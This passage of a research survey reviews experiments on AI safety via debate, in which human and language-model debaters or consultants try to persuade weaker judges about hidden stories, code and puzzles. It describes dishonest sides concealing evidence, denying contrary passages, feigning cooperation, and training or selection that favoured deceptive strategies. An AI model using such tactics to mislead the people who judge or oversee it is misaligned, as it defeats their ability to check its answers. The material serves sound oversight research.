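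Michael and colleagues published transcripts of the same question under both protocols, which they chose because they illustrate the difference well. In the story "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The wrong answer is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, but it has strong support in the text, where Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

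This line helped persuade the judge, who was 70% in favour of the wrong answer after one round. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car, so that the authorities will blame the Cubans. The dishonest debater did not contest this evidence. The debate ended after three rounds, with the judge 99% sure of the correct answer.

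The consultant arguing for the wrong answer used the same line about the United States and never mentioned the planted invoice. This judge was suspicious and asked what a debater on the other side would say. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were later arrested but called the case for the other answer a "tough sell". The judge then demanded the opening and closing passages of the story, neither of which mattered. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

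Judges' failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies. In the feedback sessions, judges learned to ask for the text surrounding a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not covered. Dishonest consultants learned that they could deny that any contrary evidence existed, or appear cooperative to calm a suspicious judge. With a story of a few thousand words, a persistent judge sometimes found the right passage anyway. Michael and colleagues expect this to become much harder when there is more material to search and the expert is better at hiding evidence.

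Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges believed dishonest consultants more often than dishonest debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because judges don't trust their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent could have attacked it but did not.

### Mistakes by judges and honest debaters

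The researchers tagged every wrong verdict in the human sessions with its likely causes, often more than one. Their percentages correspond to about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case counts for about four percentage points.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
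| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |

In a third of the debates that went wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, so nobody could answer the deciding argument. Requiring one more round would prevent both errors. Michael and colleagues think better-trained judges and stronger debaters would also make most of the other errors rarer. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, seems less hopeful about this test. In his slides for the *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), he notes that the result took many months of intensive work and that few easy gains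 in accuracy may remain.

Honest debaters sometimes hurt their own case by saying something false. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater would lose for any exposed lie, but Michael and colleagues did not impose this rule because honest debaters make mistakes too. They asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned sharply against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Two of the wrong verdicts came after the honest debater was caught making a false statement, and in at least one debate an honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

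The error analysis can't show that debate would become more accurate if both sides improved. It covers only the debates the honest side lost, so it turns up the honest side's mistakes. Dishonest debaters may have missed just as many opportunities in the 130 or so debates judges got right. Michael and colleagues accept that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters failed to find or gave up on too early. These failures are hard to detect afterwards, because someone would have to invent the better lie, then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it and whether the judge would have believed it. Results from student debaters with a few months of practice can't establish what would happen under the optimal play that the 2018 proposal assumes.

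### Stronger and weaker debaters

Michael and colleagues' main evidence about skill comes from comparing human debaters with GPT-4, which was much weaker. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much of the story as people did, and in debates 35% of what it quoted was text it had quoted before. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. It may also have understood the stories less well. On the test's official leaderboard, NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, a GPT-4 system from June 2023 answered 76.2% of the hard four-option questions correctly, compared with 89.1% for people.

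GPT-4 was especially bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Some dishonest GPT-4 consultants gave the truth away when the judge asked them to summarise the story. In the debate about Pashkov, the GPT-4 debater on the wrong side itself quoted the passage about the invoice in the stolen car. Judges could tell from a clumsy lie that the model was arguing for the wrong answer, but they could never be sure that an honest consultant had left nothing out. GPT-4's honesty training may also have made it worse at lying.

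Replacing GPT-4 with human speakers raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the two add up to 12 points, with a margin of error of about 16. If the pattern is real, it is the experiment's best argument for debate, because it would mean that more capable systems make debate safer and consultancy more dangerous. But the comparison has only two levels of skill, and people and GPT-4 differ in much more than skill. Later experiments, in which language models argued about the same hidden stories, could vary the debaters' strength in smaller steps.

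### Why the results differ

| | Single-turn experiment | Two-turn experiment | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Length of the exchange | One argument per side | Argument and reply | Until the judge stopped it |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Participants who also debated and reviewed their mistakes |
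| Comparison | Story, with or without snippets | Story and snippets | A single consultant |

Michael and colleagues suggest that the open-ended length, the judge's questions and the hidden story explain their better result. All three changed at once, along with the judges' practice, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Extra rounds alone probably don't explain it. The replies in the two-turn experiment had no effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used language-model debaters on the same test, and its judges were as accurate after one round as after two. Open-ended debates may still work differently from debates with a fixed number of rounds, because debaters who don't know which speech is their last always risk having a lie exposed.

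The evidence on how the judge's questions affect debates is informal. In pilot debates without questions, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. The researchers reported no accuracy figures for these pilots.

Practice probably matters too, though the crowdworkers in the single-turn experiment improved by only about four points with experience, and did so in every condition. Michael and colleagues' judges varied widely in accuracy. The better half were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two made no mistakes in 36.

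Hiding the story from the judge seems the most likely reason. A judge who can't see the text has to rely on what the debaters say and quote, while one who can skim it for 90 seconds already gets about two thirds of the questions right and can ignore the debaters, as some crowdworkers did. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate reliably beat direct answering only when there was an information gap, which is consistent with this explanation.

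The results also conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments compared debate with different things. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group saw snippets chosen by writers on both sides, so it already had the evidence each side had found. The null results show that written arguments added nothing to that evidence. Neither experiment included a single persuader, so the results don't show that judges would have done as well with one. Michael and colleagues did include a single persuader, but they had no group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Their judges may have benefited mainly from the second debater's choice of passages, and in the debate about Pashkov a quoted passage settled the question.

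Michael and colleagues hid the stories from the judges, so they did not test judges who start with firm opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* later tested such judges.

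## Language-model debaters arguing about a text the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues needed months of work from trained people, and the GPT-4 debaters they tried as substitutes argued poorly. Once models could argue competently, researchers could run thousands of debates about the same hidden stories and vary only the debaters' strength. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which would have to happen for the 2018 proposal to work.

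### Verified quotations and selected arguments

Khan and colleagues took hard QuALITY questions about science fiction stories and kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. Two copies of a language model read the story, and one argued for the correct answer while the other argued for the most tempting wrong one. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, so each could respond only to earlier rounds. Each argument was limited to 150 words, while a lone consultant had 300 words per round, so judges read at most 900 words from the models under either protocol.

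The debaters put their quotations between special markers, and a program searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones, so a dishonest debater could not pass off an invented line as part of the story.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make the debaters more persuasive without training them. The debater writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each version beside a placeholder reply that only asserts the other answer. The debate uses the version most likely to make this model side with the debater. They also tried critique selection, in which a critic that has read the story suggests several improvements, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument.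 Neither method requires knowing the correct answer, and best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls, with little further gain above N = 16.

### Accuracy with model and human judges

With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, and N = 16, judges reached these accuracies:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

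A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The human figures come from 21 people the researchers chose for agreeing with other judges and explaining their verdicts well. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, but the direct-answering figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy with human judges matches the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. The advantage did not require best-of-N selection. Human judges of GPT-4 debates were 86% to 92% accurate in earlier batches, some of which used no selection, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both.

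Judges were also right more often when they said they were more confident. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on the same debate question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 95–98%.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no best-of-N selection. The judge was 40% accurate alone and 82.5% accurate after a debate. With a consultant, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5% when the consultant argued for an incorrect one, an average of 65%. (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, an arithmetic error.) With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to 15 points, but the 42.5-point gain from debate over the judge alone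 is far larger.

### Persuasive pairs and persuasive consultants

Making a consultant more persuasive lowers the judge's accuracy if the added skill helps the consultant more when it is wrong than when it is right. In Fleming's replication, correct consultants already persuaded the judge 97.5% of the time, so they could hardly improve, while incorrect ones succeeded 67.5% of the time and could improve much more. Khan and colleagues saw the same imbalance and suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selection mainly improves their arguments for wrong ones. Their judge was 54% accurate, which means correct consultants persuaded it only eight percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

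In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an equal improvement in both debaters cancels out. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Suppose a model's rating is A points higher when it argues for correct answers than when it argues for wrong ones. When it debates a copy of itself, the formula predicts that

honest debater's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

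Adding 100 points to both debaters' ratings doesn't change A, the honest debater's rating minus the dishonest debater's, so accuracy stays the same. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an A of about 200. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if the honest side's rating rises more than the dishonest side's.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. The trend held for three different judge models.

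The stories probably explain much of this. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Skill at searching a story helps either side, but the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer. A consultant arguing alone for an incorrect answer can leave out the best passages, so a lone consultant's skill at searching does not protect the judge.

The trend is less certain among the strongest debaters, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes it as ambiguous at the level of GPT-4. Much of the variation in ratings came from differences between models. The trend was also weaker when a different model from the judge selected the arguments. Human judges did worse with debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4-Turbo. They did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, even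 though the ratings of those two were 139 points apart, so people and models evidently find different arguments persuasive.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with smaller models. They evolved written debating strategies by keeping the winners of each tournament and having a model write variations on them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a strategy's rating correlated at 0.89 with judge accuracy on new questions. That test used only ten questions and included some strategies that the researchers had deliberately kept inept, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. In a run with 100 questions, strategies based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but strategies based on deception overtook them in the last two. Selecting for victory may therefore favour honest methods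 only at first.

### More rounds and more questions

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third. More rounds did improve consultancy, because the judge had more chances to question the consultant and became less inclined to agree.

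GPT-4-Turbo found longer arguments more persuasive even when they were worse. Debaters told to write 200 or 300 words earned higher ratings than the same models writing 100, so the researchers enforced strict word limits. Model judges also tended to favour the answer in a particular position, so each judged every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), order also affected human judges of debates about unseen detective stories. They were 63% accurate when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

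Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. When a model asked the questions, accuracy fell slightly, and in Fleming's small replication it fell from 82.5% to 75%. These results make it less likely that the judge's questions explain why Michael and colleagues got better results than the earlier experiments with human debaters.

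Judges may gain little from questions or extra rounds because the debaters don't use them well. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater chose quotations poorly, often repeating earlier evidence and leaving a decisive passage unused. In 26%, the honest debater didn't respond adequately to the opponent. In consultancies, the judge's failure to get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant contributed to 74% of the errors. Judges can ask for better evidence, but they don't know what to ask for because they haven't read the story.

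### Training the judge and the debaters

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained both the debaters and the judge. The debaters, based on Claude 2, each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for persuading the judge, while the judge learned to predict the correct answers from their arguments. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain did not come from learning to guess better.

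In initial experiments without judge training, the debaters learned a trick of conceding that the correct answer looked right at first glance, then claiming that a closer look favoured the wrong one. Training the judge alongside the debaters removed this problem. However, judges were not clearly more accurate with higher-rated debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues later found that they were.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find it after training a much smaller debater, the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3. They first had to fix the judge, because an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultancy training. If 50 of 100 consultants are right and the judge agrees with 72, it must agree with at least 22 who are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 78%. The strongest consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment got the judge to agree over 90% of the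 time, which limits accuracy to below 60%.

They therefore trained the judge on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. With this judge, debate beat consultancy by 9 points, compared with 22 in Khan and colleagues' experiment with a model judge. The two experiments also used different debaters, but much of the larger gap probably arose because Khan and colleagues' judge was too ready to agree.

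The debater then practised against itself. It wrote two versions of each speech and was trained to favour the one that worked better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end of the debate. The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. Judges of its debates were 4 percentage points more accurate across 433 questions, a small but highly significant gain. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

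Training apparently taught the debater to present evidence and the consultant to say what happened to convince one particular judge, which helps explain the difference. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's improvement also carried over to an untrained judge, GPT-4o, much more reliably than the consultant's.

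Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two fairer forms of consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's case.

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

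Hearing both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 points, and at most 2 can come from the debaters answering each other. Even those 2 points may reflect differences in training, because the consultants had only practised alone. A second speech brought no gain, which also suggests that replies mattered little.

The earlier estimate from the quiz experiment with Claude implied that debate could help only if replies made the lies less convincing. In the hidden-story experiments, accuracy rises even though replies contribute almost nothing, because one side has better evidence to quote. Small models may be poor at rebuttal, so stronger models could still gain more from it.

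### Fact checks in invented worlds

A 2026 experiment measured how often the dishonest debater won when the judge could check some of the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

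The judge could not read the description, and no program verified quotations, but the judge could submit a limited number of claims to another model that had the description. For each claim, that model replied that the description supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
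| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-check figure, which comes from only 39. Allowing two checks increased the dishonest debater's wins with the 70B judge from 6 to 30. The improvement with 20 checks is plausible but uncertain, because even if the true rate were still 5.3%, a sample of 39 debates would contain no dishonest wins about one time in eight.

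About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began with a misleading fact check of the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether anyone had disputed it. The checker replied "no" when it should have replied that the text did not address the claim, and the judge counted this against the honest debater, who had the main fact right. Asking about several parts of a claim at once makes this error more likely, because one unsupported detail can lead the checker to reject the whole claim.

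About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors arose instead when the judge checked a claim made by the dishonest debater, the checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case, even though the confirmed fact was irrelevant to the question. A judge with one or two checks can verify only one or two claims, and these judges gave the claims they checked too much weight.

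Both errors can also occur when a program checks the quotations. One of Radhakrishnan's transcripts concerns a story in which a man named Dan guides an alien, Blote, who is looking for a time machine. The question is whether Dan takes him to a time machine factory or a prison. The honest debater quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and their machine passes through a barred door. The program marked this quotation as unverified, which its strict rule could do because of a harmless copying error. The dishonest debater had several genuine, verified quotations about a company called Time, Incorporated, but none showed that Dan had taken Blote to a factory.

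Without fact checks, the 70B judge had no way to verify claims, yet it was right 98% of the time. This seems to conflict with the idea that debate needs evidence liars can't forge, but the result is harder to interpret because the experiment did not measure how often the judge would have chosen correctly from the question and answers alone. The dishonest debaters may also have been too truthful. In the published debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater accepted that iron output had risen and that the rival had lost toll revenue. It argued only that these facts mattered less than they seemed, though a more ruthless debater could have denied both.

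### Evidence that a liar cannot forge

Khan and colleagues tested the value of verified quotations by removing different parts of the debates. Model judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. They did better with both arguments and quotations, and best with quotations alone. The order was the same in consultancy. On balance, therefore, the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side, but the quotations helped the judges more.

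This agrees with the earlier result from Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges did no better with snippets and arguments than with snippets alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' experiment, 81% relied mostly on quotations. Debate about hidden texts therefore probably succeeds partly by retrieving evidence. The two debaters search a long text for the passages that best support opposite answers, and the judge compares those passages.

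Retrieval cannot fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants can use verified quotations too. Unlike a debater, a consultant faces no opponent with a reason to find the passages left out. Such an opponent could be valuable wherever the relevant evidence is in a fixed record that nobody has time to read. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources, data or experiments in this way. They warn that without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative version of the story and the judge could not discover it. They leave open whether the method works when the evidence is much larger than a short story, or when a debater's knowledge cannot be traced to any source.

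The debaters' honesty training is another reason for caution, because models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded the debate, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting their prompts and using the most tempting wrong answer, which usually has some real support in the story. They still do not claim that their results extend to deceptive models.

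Hiding the text also limits what these experiments can show about supervising more capable systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the judge as artificially limited, because hiding information does not weaken its reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues that the gap between debaters and judges should ideally span several abilities, such as reasoning and creativity as well as factual knowledge. In Khan and colleagues' main test with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo could have answered nearly all the questions itself if it had read the stories.

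## Mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge can see in full

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the honest debater has to show the judge a mistake in reasoning rather than find a better quotation, and the judge has to follow the demonstration. Khan and colleagues briefly tried such debates and found no gain over direct answering. But their judge was the same model as the debaters, so they weren't testing whether debate helps a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the first broad test with weaker judges.

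### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues turned nine question sets into choices between a correct and an incorrect answer, and drew 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One was QuALITY, another asked yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third paired questions from GPQA, a very hard science test, with an expert's explanation. Five other sets, in which the judge saw the same text as the debaters, covered school mathematics, formal logic, general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth set combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

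The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model wrote 32 short programs for each problem, and Kenton and colleagues kept one that gave the right result and one that did not. The logic problems came from PrOntoQA, which supplies invented facts such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion follows. The researchers created the incorrect answer by negating the statements in the correct chain of reasoning. The dishonest debater therefore had to defend definite errors that a careful judge could in principle find.

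Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all of them far behind current models. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round the debater used the most persuasive of four drafts. Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy on every type of task. The comparison between debate and direct answering was much less uniform:

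| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text problems in full view | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Direct answering better | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Direct answering better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

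Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for problems the judge can see in full. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the debaters. So the evidence that debate helps a weaker judge here is one modest effect, which would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

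A smaller replication in 2024 used only GSM8K problems. A model generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs, and seven models debated them in a single turn before four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering. The judges' preferences among debaters had little to do with the debaters' mathematical ability. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven, although it was among the best at mathematics, and both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 first.

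### Why debate beat consultancy but not direct answering

A judge who can see the problem often already has the right answer, so listening to a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half of the time tends to make the judge less accurate. In a debate, the two sides argue for opposing answers. If their influence largely cancels out, the judge ends up near the answer it would have given alone, so debate beats assigned consultancy but not direct answering.

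To beat direct answering, debate has to correct more wrong answers than it introduces. Suppose the judge alone has accuracy a, and that debate corrects a share g of the judge's wrong answers but overturns a share f of the right ones. Then

accuracy after debate = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g,

which is higher than a only if g/f exceeds a/(1 − a). When the story is hidden and the judge is guessing, a is about 50%, so debate helps as soon as g is larger than f. For a judge who solves 80% of the problems alone, g has to be more than four times f. Out of 100 problems, this judge gets 20 wrong. If debates corrected half of those, the gain of ten would vanish once they talked the judge out of one in eight of the 80 right answers.

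Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates on formal logic, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opposing case, but the judge failed to use that information. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 about disputes narrowed to one inference. The inferences in these debates were simple by human standards.

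The 12 debates on common misconceptions went wrong for other reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the assigned answer. In two, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question. In another two, the honest debater argued badly. The judge made a logical error in one of the remaining debates, and the other depended on a fact that the judge could not have checked without an outside source.

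Changes to the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and about as well when debaters used their first draft instead of the best of four. Whether debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better reasoning by the debaters. They also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so models are unfamiliar with judging debates and might do better with some specific training.

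### Consultants who choose their own answer

Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline because it makes the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. If a consultant is right on 80 of 100 questions and the judge always believes it, accuracy is 80% when the consultant chooses its answers and 50% when experimenters assign them. A debate with 75% accuracy would beat assigned consultancy by 25 points and lose to open consultancy by 5.

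In Roger's full proposal, developers train the consultant to argue as convincingly as possible for whichever side it chooses, then treat that side as the answer. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, even a model with hidden aims earns more reward by arguing for the truth.

Roger also described cases where this would beat debate, such as when the judge's verdicts are very noisy. Suppose arguments for the truth score one point higher on average than arguments for falsehoods, but each score varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of ten points. In a debate, where the higher score wins, the honest side would win only about 53% of the time. A consultant that knew the averages but could not predict the noise would always do best to argue for the truth.

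In a long calculation, a consultant free to choose its answer can work through the steps and then defend the result. A debater with an assigned answer has less reason to do the calculation openly, since half the time it would support the opponent. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with training, would beat debate on QuALITY, and a 50% chance that it would on GPQA.

In the comments on *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had used the assigned design defended it as a way to measure how much a judge learns from each protocol. That is easier to see when the odds start even, because the judge gains nothing by simply deferring. The same researcher pointed out that debaters could also choose their answers, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is an open form of debate.

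Another commenter disputed the assumption that a consultant speaking alone is more convincing when arguing for the truth. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them may accept it. A judge who sees both knows that one must be wrong, and each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable systems, but considered it an empirical question when this starts to matter and for which tasks.

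Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate by reanalysing their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. For open debate, they used the same debates and treated the debater with the preferred answer as having chosen it. The judges therefore did not know that a consultant or debater was being treated as having chosen its answer.

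In open consultancy, judges sided with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy was close to what Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved alone, as it would be if they always deferred to the consultant. The first published figures were lower because an error used the judge's preferred answer in place of the consultant's. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate on hidden texts. On problems the judge could see in full, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Roger's objection was correct about the numbers, since debate's lead over consultancy disappeared once the consultant could choose which answer to defend.

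However, judges in open debate did much better when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, and only a little worse when it had chosen the right one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the consultant is right on 80 of 100 questions, a judge who always believes it is 80% accurate. A judge who accepts 68 of the right answers after a debate and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is also 80% accurate, but has caught more than half of the errors. Those 12 rejections matter when verdicts serve as rewards in training, because they penalize wrong answers.

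### Adding a critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared open consultancy with a debate in which both sides choose their positions, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and a longer paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the debate, a proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further speeches without changing position, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Open consultancy is the same except that there is no critic.

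The first experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and the result must match the official answer exactly.

The proposers were right more often than wrong, so a judge could score well on plain accuracy by approving everything. The researchers used macro-F1 instead. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that receive that verdict. The F1 score combines them:

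F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge approves every solution, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%. The F1 score is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.378.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Solved alone by proposer, by judge | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate | Change in points |
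|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

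The three large gains are statistically significant, but with only 120 puzzles, the true gain for the Gemini and Claude pairings could be from 6 to about 25 points. For the last two pairings, the data rule out a gain of more than a few points.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Of 45 wrong puzzle solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge accepted 22 in consultancy and 10 in debate. Of 47 by Claude, the judge accepted 33 in consultancy and still accepted 22, nearly half, in debate with a critic. The larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs in consultancy and 33% in debate. None of the three judges became more likely to reject correct solutions.

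The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt. For programming problems, the judge's instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeated the judging without these instructions, the larger Qwen judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debate barely changed. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the lower figure is the more reliable estimate. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for the puzzles.

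Telling judges to be sceptical seems to have encouraged some of them to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both described a correct program accurately, but the judge rejected it for a supposed bug that would corrupt the last entry of a list, even though the line just above prevented this.

### When the critic's help is usable

The researchers propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also check the criticism instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

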